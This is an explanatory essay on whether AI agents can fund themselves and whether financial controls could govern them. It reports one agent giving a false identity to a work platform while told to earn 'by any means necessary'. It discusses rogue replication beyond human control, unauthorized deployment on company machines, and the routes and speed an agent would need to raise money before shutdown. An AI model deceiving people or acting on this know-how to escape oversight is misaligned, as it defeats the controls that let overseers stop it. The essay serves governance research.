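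People are giving agents more direct access to money. AISI examined over 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. The survey relies on publishers' claims about what their tools can do and does not measure how well agents use them.

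### Agents that had to earn money

Agents have done poorly when researchers asked them to cover their own costs. The agents in *OpenLife* used commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and one smaller model that ran locally. They started with a balance of $600, and none earned enough to sustain itself before the money ran out. On 9 May 2026, the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day to keep the agents running.

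The first income came in mid-June, on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a short book of essays that one agent had written and published.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The agents were much better at solving a given problem than at finding one worth solving. They also met sign-up forms, phone checks and unreliable logins designed for human users, so the researchers had to create accounts for them. One agent naively accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. A dishonest buyer could easily cheat an agent like that.

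In *OpenLife*, the researchers had removed the underlying software's instruction telling agents not to seek resources, power or their own survival. They saw no attempts to seize resources or escape control in the twelve weeks, but they monitored the agents closely and could stop them at any time. The study was not a controlled experiment, and the researchers kept changing the system while it ran.

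Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes two short runs in a simulated world, where a second language model invented the replies of websites and other services. The author told both agents to make money "by any means necessary" and said they would die if they used up their computing budget. One agent had a hundred times the budget of the other.

Neither agent earned anything. The one with the small budget put much of its effort into saving and insisted on staying honest. The other looked for work more widely and submitted answers for a possible $10 tip, which it had not received when the run ended. It also gave a false identity when a work platform asked for a real one. Both agents suspected that their world was a simulation, which may have affected their behavior. The zero earnings also partly reflect what the second model considered realistic.

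Qu and colleagues mention one better result, a man's report on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. This is his own account, and it doesn't show whether the agent would have earned as much in the following weeks. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard.

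The large sums that AI systems have held came from memecoins rather than ordinary work. Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde became rich on paper because people sent them these coins or bid up the price. *Self-Sovereign Agent* reports that most agents with their own wallets depend on issuing such coins. An AI system with a lot of money is therefore likely to hold it in a thinly traded token.

### Small sums, large sums and speed

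In 2024, METR analyzed rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves and buy computing power outside human control, and found no decisive barrier to such agents acquiring resources at scale. Qu and colleagues similarly write that control by governments, cloud companies and platforms "affects prevalence, not existence".

Denton (2025), who works on payments at the Bank of England but writes in a personal capacity, emphasises the barriers instead. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* argues that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale" in today's economy, because most purchasing and employment still go through regulated firms. Even a system that uses crypto must go through these firms to exchange tokens for ordinary money. Marino and Juels agree that such exchange points allow some control, but they expect capable agents to learn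 to avoid that control.

#### Small sums

For small sums, the two sides have little to disagree about. *Self-Sovereign Agent* defines an agent as self-funding when

E[*R*] ≥ *C*

Here E[*R*] is its expected revenue over some period and *C* is its total cost, including model use, computing power, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent with costs of $15 a day needs about $5,500 a year. If it owned the 500,000 tokens in the running example, it could sell about 15 of them a day with almost no slippage. It could also pay suppliers that accept crypto directly, so it might never need dollars. Denton's argument about meaningful scale does not rule this out.

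Most agents at this level get no further because they have nothing to sell. The *OpenLife* agents failed to earn $15 a day; converting the money was not the obstacle. Better models may change this, as Qu and colleagues expect, because an agent has to be profitable at only one kind of work. They concede that fully self-funding agents do not exist yet.

#### Large sums

The sources disagree about large sums, partly because they apply different standards. Slippage of 33%, a 25% commission or a month's delay would hinder a determined seller but still leave something to spend, so none of them contradicts METR. Denton claims only that controls must create enough friction for unwanted behaviour, not that they must be perfect.

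The Binance theft supports Denton's side. The thieves had far more experience than any AI agent in these experiments, yet in the first three weeks they seem to have turned little of the money into cash. They may simply be waiting, though.

Denton proposes registering wallets that agents control, limiting their spending and flagging unusual transactions. A wallet does not show whether a person or a program holds its keys, so registration would depend on honest operators. Spending limits would be easier to enforce at exchanges and payment companies, which already identify their customers.

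#### Speed

An agent that needs a lot of money quickly is in the worst position. If it has to raise $400,000 today from the pool in the running example, selling all 500,000 tokens at once is not enough. It can raise the money if it splits the sale into ten slices and enough new buyers arrive, but it has to finish before anyone stops the sale. Qu and colleagues describe a similar race for agents that copy themselves, which survive only if new copies start faster than others can shut them down.

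An AI system might also obtain computing power without buying it. According to 80,000 Hours, METR has studied whether AI systems could start unauthorised deployments inside AI companies. Such a system would run on the company's machines, much as ROME used its team's processors for mining, and would not have to sell tokens or pass an identity check.

People may help willingly, too, as they did with Truth Terminal's Fartcoin sale. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that developers can profit from agents that depend less on any one platform, and some may release them just to see what happens. An agent needs only one person or company to sign for it, so requiring a signature is a weak barrier if the agent has enough money to share. But whoever signs can be identified and held responsible, and can change their mind.
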